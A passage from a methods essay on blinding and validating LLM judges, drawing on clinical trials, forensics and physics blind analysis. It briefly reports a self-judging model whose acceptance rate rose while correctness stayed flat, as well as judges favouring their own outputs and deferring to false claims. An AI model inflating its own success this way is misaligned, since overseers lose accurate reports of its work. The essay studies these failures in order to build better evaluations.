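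Counting what people produce removes the judge's opinion. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as AI agents spread through the company. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as those employees adopted new tools, so the increase can't be explained by adopters having always been more productive. But employees may have adopted the tools just as they took on work that suited them, or demand for the company's products may have made sales easier.

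Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend combining several imperfect measures to offset one another's weaknesses. They consider staff surveys fairly easy to run and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI much harder. Sales figures and a staff poll work well together because they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Combining two Claude judges that read the same kind of transcript adds less because they are likely to make the same mistakes, which is also why panels of similar models were worth only a few independent votes.

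An outside investigator can look at more evidence than any one of these measures provides. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe its research was twice as fast.

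Models' test scores can show that progress has accelerated without anyone having to judge why. But to attribute the acceleration to AI, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have advanced without using AI. METR's investigators were independent of the company but not blinded, because they knew both how much AI it used and how quickly its models had improved.

METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but they can't check whether someone who didn't know how fast the models had improved would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

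## What should be hidden from the judge, and what must it be shown?

Researchers who plan a study in advance, unlike METR's investigators, can decide who learns what and when. They have to hide the outcome or the condition from the judge while still showing it what it needs to score the work properly.

### Who should be blind

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. Under the guideline on blinding, researchers should report what four groups knew: the participants, the trial staff, the assessors who scored the results, and the data analysts.

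The people writing the forty market reports will notice whether they have an AI assistant, so the researchers can't blind them and should report this. Writers without the assistant may get discouraged, which would make the assistant look better than it is, or work harder to prove they don't need it, which would make it look worse. The researchers can give these writers the same interface with the AI features switched off, which prevents differences in layout from affecting the result, but the writers will still know they don't have the assistant.

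Staff who are enthusiastic about AI may give the assisted group a more thorough introduction. They can't easily do so if they read the same script to everyone and only afterwards learn who gets the assistant.

The editors should receive the reports in random order without metadata, take no other part in the trial, and apply the same rubric to both groups. Whoever analyses the data also makes choices that can change the result, such as whether to exclude a report rushed out in ten minutes. The guidelines recommend that reviewers of such cases not know which group the writer was in.

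The guidelines draw on long practice in medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies. They also cover only randomised trials. In the software company's study, the projects are already over, so the people to blind are those who write the rubric, prepare the logs and score them.

### Telling workers who will judge them

What workers know about the judge can change their work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs each. They told 103 of the workers that a graduate student would judge the captions, and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Workers earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its photograph.

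People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the other group (251 characters on average, versus 229) in less time (85 seconds, versus 94). They pasted text into 20.1 per cent of their captions, versus 10.4 per cent, which suggests they used outside tools about twice as often.

It is less clear that the people who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote worse captions. Almog and colleagues had both ChatGPT and graduate students grade every caption. ChatGPT gave this group lower grades, while the students gave it slightly higher ones. Among captions of equal length, both gave it lower grades, by 12.1 to 20.5 per cent of a standard deviation. But the announcement about the judge had changed how long the captions were, so this comparison is not fully randomized.

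In the market-report trial, both groups should therefore hear the same thing about the judge. Even then, writers who expect a model to score them may be more tempted to paste in text from their own AI tools, including writers who are supposed to work without AI. That would shrink the difference the trial is meant to measure. The company's old logs don't have this problem if the staff didn't know anyone would score their plans, but logs recorded after the scoring was announced would.

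### Removing labels and shuffling the order

Removing metadata takes little work. Somebody copies each text into a plain file, names the file with a random number, and deletes any record of the author, date, folder and software. A person who neither scores the work nor analyses the results keeps the list that links the numbers to conditions or outcomes.

Deleting the label field from every file is safer than replacing labels with "unknown". Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges preferred texts labelled "expert", then "human", then "LLM", with "unknown" last. If only the AI labels were changed to "unknown", the assisted reports might do even worse than before.

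Presenting the texts in random order protects against changes in the judge's standards. An editor may grow stricter during the afternoon, and if the assisted reports come first, the change will look like a benefit of AI. Shuffling the reports spreads the effect over both groups. If the judge is a language model, scoring each text in a separate call also stops one text from affecting the score of the next.

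Traces inside the work are harder to deal with. If a report ends with the assistant's offer to expand on any of the points, deleting that line helps hide the condition but also removes a defect that a client would have seen. The researchers could count such leftovers as a separate result, then delete them before the editors score the rest. They shouldn't rewrite every report in a uniform style, because style is part of what the editors are judging.

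### Cutting the log at the moment of decision

The company needs to score plans without showing the judge what came of them. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write a rule for where the plan ends, such as "immediately before the assistant first changes a file".
2. Have a program apply the rule, or a person who doesn't know which projects were released.
3. Keep only the text before the cut, without metadata and under a random number.
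4. Have the judge score each text in a separate call.
5. Lock the scores, and only then match them with the release records.

The rule for where the text stops must not depend on what happened later. To cut it "just before the first serious mistake", someone would have to read on and decide what the mistake was, so the outcome would influence the cut.

Even a good rule lets some hints about the outcome reach the judge. A user's first message may describe an attempt that failed the week before, or include a long error message from it. The most awkward case is a plan that the user revised after an early failure. If the company scores the revised plan, the judge learns from phrases such as "since the migration broke, we'll now do it in two stages" that the project got into trouble early, and such projects are probably less likely to ship.

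Suppose that 30 of the 100 unreleased projects and 10 of the 100 released ones have such a revised plan, and that the judge takes a point off each. This creates a false gap of 0.2 points, with a t of about 1.4, well below the 7.1 that a one-point shift produced when the judge saw every ending. But with 1,000 projects in each group, the same gap would have a t of about 4.5.

The company could score only the original plans, but teams would then get no credit for replanning well. It could also score the revised plans and compare them only with one another. All of those projects had an early failure, so knowing about it helps the judge much less in telling which ones shipped.

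### Judging before the outcome exists

The surest way to keep an outcome from a judge is to score the work before the outcome exists. The company would finalize its rubric and prompt, score each new plan on the day the user finishes it, store the dated score, and compare the scores with the releases months later. Neither the judge nor whoever wrote the rubric could know the result, and it couldn't be in the model's training data.

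This takes time, and the company couldn't use the 200 logs it already has. It would also have to keep the scores secret until the projects ended. If a manager saw a 2 and cancelled the project, the low score would have caused the failure it predicted. If the user saw the 2 and wrote a better plan, a bad plan would appear to have led to success.

### Separate judges for cause and result

The company can look up which projects it released, but many researchers have only the log and need a judge to decide whether the session succeeded. That judge should read the original request and the end of the session, and a second judge should score the planning from the plan alone. Otherwise the ending may influence the planning score, and an impressive plan may lead the success judge to overrate a half-finished product.

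The same model can make both calls, provided that they share no context. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that an earlier score can persist as a tag on a revised text, a label that one stage passes to the next, or the result of the judge's own previous round. These traces need to be removed even if the later judge has tools to check the facts, because judges with database access still deferred to false claims in *Grounded but Not Immune*.

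While testing their prompts, Almog and colleagues found that when ChatGPT graded a caption on three criteria at once, it sometimes gave identical grades and the same justification for each. They then wrote a separate prompt for each criterion and made each call independent. Grading all the captions this way cost $11.67. Whole session logs are much longer than captions, but most studies should be able to afford an extra call per case.

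### Recording a verdict before revealing more

Some facts that a judge needs can also bias the judgment. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a smudged print from a crime scene with the suspect's print, but after seeing the suspect's print, the examiner may start to find its features in the smudge. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a procedure that forensic scientists developed for this situation, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features, and only then sees the suspect's print. After that, the examiner may make only certain changes to the first analysis and has to document them.

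An expanded version also sets the order in which experts consider any further information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist should examine the body before hearing anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same idea to detectives, who should watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements. It also describes how the FBI came to emphasise a linear approach, partly because investigators found circular reasoning behind the bureau's mistaken linking of an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint.

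The company could use this method to see how much its judge's scores depend on knowing how a project ended. The judge scores the plan from the cut log, and the company locks that score. A new call then scores the plan from the whole log, without seeing the first score, which might anchor it. Suppose the average for released projects rises from 3.1 to 3.4 and the average for unreleased ones falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Showing the judge what came after the plan has then widened the gap by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. Some of that increase may reflect flaws in the plans that later events exposed, but the company should use the first scores to test its claim about planning.

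Some forensic examiners object to withholding context because they believe it makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the process with a network of linked probabilities. In his model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches. If a confession influences the examiner's fingerprint match and the court also hears about the confession, it is counted twice. A judge that uses the outcome to score planning makes the same mistake, because the company will compare those scores with the outcome.

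Someone has to know the whole file to decide what to reveal and when. In some settings it's also hard to withhold anything. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene investigators, finds it unclear how they could follow the procedure in practice. A session log is easier to reveal in stages than a crime scene.

### Disguising the data from the analyst

Even if the judge never learns an outcome, the company's analyst can bias the result by adjusting the rubric and prompt until the gap looks right. Particle physicists run the same risk when they decide which data to keep and which corrections to apply. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces blind analysis in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who noticed how many such decisions lay behind one group's claim to have found free quarks. He suggested that the group analyse its data blind, and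 it published no further results on free quarks.

*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a procedure in which a team settles its selection of data, its classifications and its statistics on simulated data, agrees to accept whatever result follows, and then puts in the real data without changing anything. A team can also develop its method on some early real data, as long as it leaves those data out of the final result. If the company set aside 40 of its 200 logs for this, the standard error would rise from 0.141 to 0.158, and the smallest gap with a t of 2 would rise from 0.28 to 0.32 points. That loss of precision seems small compared with the benefit of being able to revise the prompt freely.

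Physicists have also found ways to work on real data without seeing the answer. The KTeV experiment measured a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. As *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) explains, its software disguised the result:

hidden value = ±1 × true value + c

The constant c and the choice of plus or minus were both random and secret. The constant hid the answer, and the unknown sign kept the team from seeing whether each change to the analysis raised or lowered it. This method works for measuring the size of a quantity, but physicists don't use it to test whether an effect exists, which is the company's question.

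The neutrino telescope ANTARES's search for neutrinos from the Sun is a closer model. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) describes how the researchers shifted the recorded time of every event by a random amount. They could examine each event closely but couldn't tell whether it had come from the Sun. The company could similarly shuffle the "released" and "unreleased" labels among the logs while the analyst works on the prompt. The analyst would still notice unreadable files or a rubric that gives almost everyone a 4, but wouldn't know whether a change to the prompt had widened the real gap between released and unreleased logs.

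Another method, salting, mixes fake data with real data. In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), researchers replaced some real events with artificial ones that resembled the signal. The analysts knew how the procedure worked but didn't learn the number of fakes, 393, until the end. The company could add invented logs in which good plans lead to release, so that its analyst couldn't tell how much of an observed gap was real.

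Blind analysis usually takes longer. A problem in the hidden part of the data may also go unnoticed until the end, for example if the log-cutting program failed mostly on released projects. Physicists have an unwritten rule that a team changes nothing after unblinding unless people would think it stupid not to. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives an example of such an exception, a dark matter search in which every candidate event appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

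Other people can check the analysis before the result is known. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, the BABAR collaboration at first had reservations about blind analysis but later made it the standard method. Reviewers often criticised an analysis and the team changed it while the result was still hidden. That would be the time for the company to ask a colleague about the rubric and, if there are several judges, to decide how to combine their scores.

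### Hiding the model's verdict from the people who check it

The company will probably want people to check some of the judge's scores. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which the checker sees the model's score first and corrects it if necessary. People who do this tend to agree with the model even when it is wrong, especially under time pressure. If the team then feeds their corrections back into the judge's prompt, it is partly training the judge on its own scores.

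*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment on this kind of influence. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches, and judged a face more similar if they had read that facial recognition software rated it as similar. The researchers had assigned the software's scores at random.

Checkers should therefore record their own scores before they see the model's. This is slow and expensive. In the caption experiment, three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to grade everything, and Almog and colleagues paid them $6,480 in total. People who work without a machine's suggestion also interpret a rubric differently and revise their criteria as they see more examples. The company could let its checkers practise on the 40 logs it has set aside and settle the criteria before they grade the rest.

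Alternatively, experts can list the points that a good answer must contain, and a model can then search each text for them. This saves a lot of reading, and the experts set the standard without seeing the model's opinion. It would probably work better for market reports, where the expected content is fairly definite, than for plans, whose quality depends on how the steps fit together.

### When the judge knows too little

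Each of these methods withholds information from the judge, and a judge that lacks information it needs may still return confident verdicts. *trajectory-judge* describes a test with faults that left an agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected the faults, because it would have seen exactly the same text without them. Anyone who looked only at the flagged faults would have thought the judge was fairly good at detecting them.

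Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a judge could see on seven public datasets. They call a judge "blind" if it lacks the material that the work had to respect, such as a source article or the user's instructions. "Uninformed" is a clearer word, because blinding means something else in medicine. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that its sources didn't give the cost. An uninformed judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three attempts. When the judge could read the sources, it found a price range per square foot in them.

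A more expensive model didn't make up for a missing source document. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 factual claims and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

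Giving the judge a correct reference answer had very different effects on two tasks:

| What the judge saw besides the work | Balanced accuracy on news summaries | Balanced accuracy on questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A news article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge that relies on one reference summary will call a true sentence unsupported if the reference omits it. The judge wrongly flagged 31 per cent of correct sentences when shown only the article, and 70 per cent when also shown the reference. These figures come from one dataset and one judge, and they depend on a second model that decided whether each complaint matched a known error. When a question has one right answer, the reference shows whether an answer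 is correct, and part of its advantage is simply that a correct answer repeats it.

Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. The judge made 20.9 false complaints per sound answer with another question's source, 12.4 with no source, and 7.5 with the right one. So if the company wants its judge to check a plan against the software the plan was meant to change, it should provide the code as it was when the plan was written. The current code would be the wrong source, and it would also show the judge whether the project had shipped.

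Criticism from an uninformed judge can make work worse if someone acts on it. In one experiment, a judge that had seen neither the instructions nor the requirements criticised a model's responses, and the model then revised them. The share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84 to 70 per cent. The share rose to 87 per cent when the model was only told to revise, and to 88 per cent when the judge knew the instructions. In another version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and the share still fell by 8 points. A company that returns planning scores to its staff may run a similar risk if its judge is uninformed.

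Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves, failed, but the broad contrasts between informed and uninformed judges held up better. The researchers expected an uninformed judge to do worse if they also hid the question, but its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. They suspect the question had led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and reject anything else. The predictions are in a private file, so readers can't yet confirm when they were written.

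Other evidence suggests that judges fall back on their own beliefs. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts on 1,200 model answers to difficult questions with those of experts, including financial professionals. Without a correct reference, the language model judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement with the experts fell from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer served as the reference. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but they would presumably have the same difficulty with the ones they can't.

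A reference helps only if it is correct. When Krumdick and colleagues introduced errors into the experts' references, agreement dropped below what judges achieved without any reference. Such errors can easily occur by accident. Of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for a widely used benchmark, 15 were wrong or contained faulty reasoning.

### Show what defines the criterion, hide what only predicts the verdict

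These findings suggest that the judge should see whatever defines the criterion and nothing that merely helps to predict the verdict. A surrounding fact should be shown only if changing it, while the work stays the same, could change the score the work deserves. For example, the judge needs to know the codebase because the same plan can be sensible for one codebase and hopeless for another. The judge shouldn't know that the project was released six months later, because the release doesn't make the plan any better.

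| Material | Judge scoring the plan | Editor scoring a market report | Judge deciding whether a project succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request or brief | Show | Show | Show |
| Code or data available when the work was done | Show | Show | Show if needed to check the result |
| The plan | Show | Hide | Hide |
| The finished product | Hide | Show | Show |
| Whether the worker had AI help | Hide if it varies | Hide | Hide if it varies |
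| Scores from other judges | Hide | Hide | Hide |

A model answer passes the test only where there is a single right answer. Many different plans could work for the same project, so the company shouldn't give its judge a model plan. A plan from a project that shipped would be a particularly bad choice, because the judge would reward plans for resembling one that succeeded.

Material that defines the criterion may also contain a clue to the outcome, such as a design document with a later note about the release. The company could probably give its judge only the relevant passages. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the sentences most relevant to each claim made up 11 per cent of the source, and a judge that saw only those found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the full text. It also made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per sound answer instead of 3.36, so the result fell short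 of the standard the researchers had set.

The rule doesn't work when the feature being judged also reveals the condition. An editor has to read a report's prose to judge it, and the prose may show that a model wrote it. Researchers can still ask the editors to guess which reports had AI help and measure how often they guess correctly.

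## What makes a judge falsifiable?

Hiding the outcome from a judge removes one source of error, but the scores could still measure something other than planning. To make its judge falsifiable, the software company has to write down, before it sees any results, which scores would show that the judge doesn't measure planning and which claims it will withdraw if it gets those scores. If the company doesn't define failure in advance, it can explain away any odd score, as Deslon did with the apricot trees. And unless it commits to withdrawing specific claims, it can mention a failed test in an appendix and keep its conclusion.

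### Claims that depend on passing

*ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tied consequences of this kind to a panel of LLM judges. Four language models made small trading decisions from cryptocurrency prices and explained each one. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The method is meant for the months or years before an investment's outcome is known.

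The researchers decided beforehand what each level of agreement between the judges would allow them to publish. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. At 0.4 or more, they could report a ranking. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they could report only a problem with the method, and below 0.2 they would publish no ranking.

Overall agreement was 0.72, but it was only 0.202 on the criterion of whether an explanation took account of limits such as available cash. Three statistically significant differences between models on that criterion therefore no longer counted as findings.

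The ranking also had to stay the same when any one judge was removed. All three judges had written some of the explanations, so this tested whether a judge had favoured its own work. Claude stayed in first place even without its own vote, but the order of the other three models changed. That change triggered a preplanned check by a fourth judge, which found a difference of 0.04 points between two of those models, with an interval that included zero. The researchers reported a tie.

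Agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share, so Chang and colleagues also planted 100 artificial explanations. Half were wordy, confident and wrong, and half were correct but no longer than 60 words. The researchers had written that the judges rewarded substance if the short, correct explanations scored within 0.3 points of the ordinary ones, and length if they scored more than 0.5 points lower. The ordinary explanations averaged 4.35, the wrong ones 1.44 and the short, correct ones 1.54.

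Some of that 2.81-point penalty may be fair, because the short explanations contained no hedging and the rubric scored the handling of uncertainty. But correct explanations should score far above wrong ones. The penalty also affected the main result, since 84 per cent of Gemini's ordinary explanations were under 60 words and none of Claude's were. The researchers therefore claimed only that Claude led under this rubric, not that it was the best investor.

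### Swapping the ending

The company's biggest worry is k, the amount by which its judge raises a score on learning that a project succeeded. It can measure k by giving the judge the same log with two different endings:

1. For each of the 200 logs, write one ending in which the project succeeds and one in which it fails, similar in length and tone, and replace the real ending with each in turn.
2. Score the two versions in separate calls, in random order, with the same prompt.
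3. Subtract the score with the failed ending from the score with the successful one, and average the 200 differences.

Both versions contain the same plan, so the average difference should be zero if the judge scores only the plan. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their average is 0.8/√200, or 0.057, and the 95 per cent interval is about plus or minus 0.11 points.

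That is precise enough for a pass mark of 0.2. The judge passes if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the average must be within 0.09 points of zero. A judge with no shift would pass about 88 per cent of the time, and one with a shift of 0.2 would pass 2.5 per cent of the time.

A result shouldn't count as a pass just because it is "not significant". With 20 logs, the interval would be about plus or minus 0.37, and the test would usually miss a shift of 0.3. The company should also estimate the standard deviation from a few trial logs before it sets the mark. If the standard deviation were 1.2, it would need 450 logs for the same precision.

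A judge that passes could still have a shift of almost 0.2, so the company should not claim that planning matters unless the gap between released and unreleased projects is clearly larger than 0.2. With a standard error of 0.141, the gap would have to be at least 0.48 for its whole confidence interval to lie above 0.2.

Both endings should be artificial. If the company compared a real ending with an invented one, the judge might react to clumsy writing rather than to the outcome. The rest of the log is a harder problem, because a session full of reverted changes still looks like a failure even if it ends with "perfect, merging now". The test may therefore underestimate k. The company should also measure the shift separately for released and unreleased projects, because opposite shifts could cancel out. With 100 logs in each group, the interval for each group's shift would be about plus or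 minus 0.16.

Even a careful judge could fail this test if it believes that good plans tend to succeed. The company should still reject such a judge, because the company wants to test that belief.

If the company cuts off each log after the plan, it has no endings to swap, but it can still edit any remaining hints, such as a remark that an earlier migration broke.

### When the right answer is no difference

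A judge that compares two texts should call a tie when they are identical. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some answers as better than others. Each judge saw two copies of the better answer and, in a separate call, the better answer beside a worse one of similar length. The test is named after dark current, the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

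The researchers set two thresholds beforehand, and a judge had to meet both with 95 per cent confidence to pass. It had to prefer one of two identical answers less than 5 per cent of the time and choose the better of two different answers at least 75 per cent of the time.

When shown two copies of the same answer, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.6 35B never preferred one to the other, whether the prompt was neutral or strict. But with the strict prompt, both fell short of the threshold for choosing the better answer when the answers differed. Qwen2.5 called a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons where one answer was better, compared with one tie under the neutral prompt. A judge that always called a tie would score perfectly on identical pairs, so that test is useful only alongside one where one answer is better.

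A judge that makes no errors in 102 pairs may still have a nonzero error rate, but that rate is probably below 2.9 per cent. Showing that the rate is probably below 5 per cent takes at least 59 pairs without an error, because a judge that errs 5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 pairs right in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). In a later run, gpt-oss-120b made two errors in 102 pairs. Its observed error rate was 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 6 per cent, so the researchers didn't certify it.

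Identical pairs are also an easy test for a judge. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts. But it never called a tie on 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently and met the same requirements, even though it saw each pair in both orders. For 58 of those 60 pairs, it chose the same position in both orders. A company testing whether its judge reports differences that don't exist should therefore include reworded copies of the same plan.

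A negative control is a trait that the supposed cause can't affect. In the market-report trial, the editors could also rate the difficulty of each client's brief. The clients wrote their briefs before the coin toss, so the AI assistant can't have changed them. If the editors rate the briefs for assisted reports as easier, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, they are probably reacting to signs of AI help. With 20 reports in each group, though, the test would usually miss a bias of 0.4 standard deviations, so finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that the editors are unbiased.

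The company could have its judge rate a block of standard instructions that appears word for word in every log. Any difference in these ratings between released and unreleased projects would be the judge's error. But such familiar text may be easy to rate consistently, even if the ending influences the judge's rating of a plan. A good negative control therefore takes about as much judgement as the real criterion.

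Shuffling the outcome labels after scoring tests the analysis rather than the judge. The company labels 100 of the scored logs "released" at random, calculates the gap, and repeats this a thousand times. Because the labels are random, about 5 per cent of the gaps should be significant. If five judges had scored each log and the analyst had wrongly counted their 1,000 scores as separate cases, about 30 per cent would be significant, under the earlier assumptions about the judges' errors.

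A judge that reads the endings would pass this test, because shuffling the labels also separates them from the endings that influenced the scores. To detect a leak, the company has to change the outcome before the judge reads the log.

### When the score should change

A judge that gave every plan a 3 would pass the tests with swapped endings, reworded copies and the negative control. The company therefore also needs to change some plans in ways that should change their scores.

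*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges responded to edits that should change their verdict and to edits that shouldn't. The judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose a study found that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. Reordering the clauses of that claim shouldn't change the verdict, but deleting "may" or extending the claim to all basins should.

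Three people decided whether the edited sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. If the answers had come from a model, the judges might have made the same mistakes as that model, and the test would have counted those mistakes as correct.

The seven judges kept their verdict for 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered. Even the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught only 56 per cent. The judges caught 38 per cent of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, 26 per cent of those that made it express more certainty, and only 21 per cent of deleted hedges. Chen and colleagues had predicted the difference between scope and certainty, and had written that they would consider the prediction refuted if the gap was below 10 points. The gap was 12.1 points, and fewer than one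 in 500 random shuffles of the two kinds of edit produced one as large.

The annotators also found mistakes in the test. A model had padded some sentences with phrases meant to be harmless, such as "as is well known", but in 67 per cent of the first 46 cases most annotators thought the padding changed how much the sentence claimed. Filtering out such phrases reduced this to 11 per cent. The annotators still disagreed about some longer versions, so the researchers dropped both kinds of edit that added length, as their rules required. The 94.5 per cent figure therefore covers only changes of format, tone and word order, and a judge that favours longer claims could still have scored well.

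Planting defects is the simplest way to create a real difference. The company could copy 40 plans, half from each group, and damage each copy, for example by deleting the check for one step or by moving a step ahead of something it depends on. The person who damages them shouldn't know which projects shipped. If the judge scores the damaged plans as highly as the originals, the company can't say that the judge measures planning.

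In *Certifying the Judge*, Hersch, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested judges for defects of this kind. The judges scored theorems and specifications written in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to *CertJudge*, another summary of the work, each judge compared a candidate with a correct reference version. The researchers tested four properties: how the judge scored identical versions, whether its score fell when they inserted bugs, whether it fell when they removed parts of the specification, and whether it stayed stable across repeated runs and reworded prompts.

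They combined the results into an index and compared it with human ratings for eight judge configurations. The rank correlation was between 0.74 and 0.91, depending on which human labels they used. The eight included random scoring, which any reasonable test should rank near the bottom, so a high correlation was fairly easy to achieve. A more useful finding is that a judge's response to removed specifications best predicted its agreement with people, followed by its response to inserted bugs. Identity and stability were weaker predictors on their own.

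Missing defects seems to be a common failure. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models, now old, judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written for school exercises. The judges recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback.

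Overall accuracy hides this problem when most of the work is good. If 90 per cent of the feedback is valid, a judge that accepts 96 per cent of the valid feedback and rejects 25 per cent of the invalid feedback is right 88.9 per cent of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right 90 per cent of the time.

Such a judge also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose one AI tutor gives invalid feedback 10 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. The judge would accept 93.9 per cent of the first tutor's feedback and 89.7 per cent of the second's, so a 20-point difference would look like about 4 points. A study that found "no difference" with this judge would therefore be very weak evidence that two tutors give equally valid feedback.

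A majority vote reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent, because most of the judges accepted the same bad feedback. When AICET's researchers instead rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges objected, the largest error fell to 2.8 per cent.

Judges can do much better when the defect is clear. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, a differently written program that did the same thing, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every allowed input to confirm which were correct. None of three newer judges preferred one correct program to the other. All three chose the correct program over the faulty one often enough to pass the 75 per cent mark, and two did so in at least 95 per cent of comparisons. But the tasks came from eight simple templates, and a flawed plan is harder to recognise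 than a program that gives a wrong number.

### A check the judge never sees

Planting defects in the work shows whether a judge catches the mistakes its users thought of. A hidden check compares the judge's verdicts on ordinary work with a fact that never appears in any prompt.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used this method on a model that learned from its own verdicts. Qwen3 4B answered school mathematics problems without reasoning at length and judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to produce more of the answers it had accepted. Neither the judging nor the training used the correct solutions. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would have thought the model had improved.

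The judge can overstate the model's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When 20 per cent of answers were correct, the limit was about 80 points and the actual overstatement was 73.5. When the model reasoned step by step and got most answers right, the overstatement was about 9 to 13 points. A hidden check is therefore most valuable when the work is difficult and much of it is wrong.

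Other judges made the same mistakes. Zhou required three models from different families to all accept an answer, and they still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong ones after training. When the judge was told to recompute each answer, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers on a smaller set of problems. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers.

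This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a test with computer programs, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, which a plan doesn't have.

The company can still use a hidden check for part of its rubric. A score of 5 requires a way of checking each step, so someone who hasn't seen the scores could take a sample of plans and work out what share of the steps in each plan have one. If that share is no higher for plans scored 5 than for plans scored 3, the judge isn't following the rubric. The company shouldn't keep revising the prompt to make the scores fit the counts, because the check would then no longer be hidden.

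The company can't use the releases as its hidden check because it wants to know whether good planning leads to releases. If it trusted its judge because the scores matched the releases, it would be assuming the link it wants to test. *AgentVidBench* could compare its judge's scores with the correctness of the agents' answers because it was evaluating the judge.

### Fixing the judge before it scores

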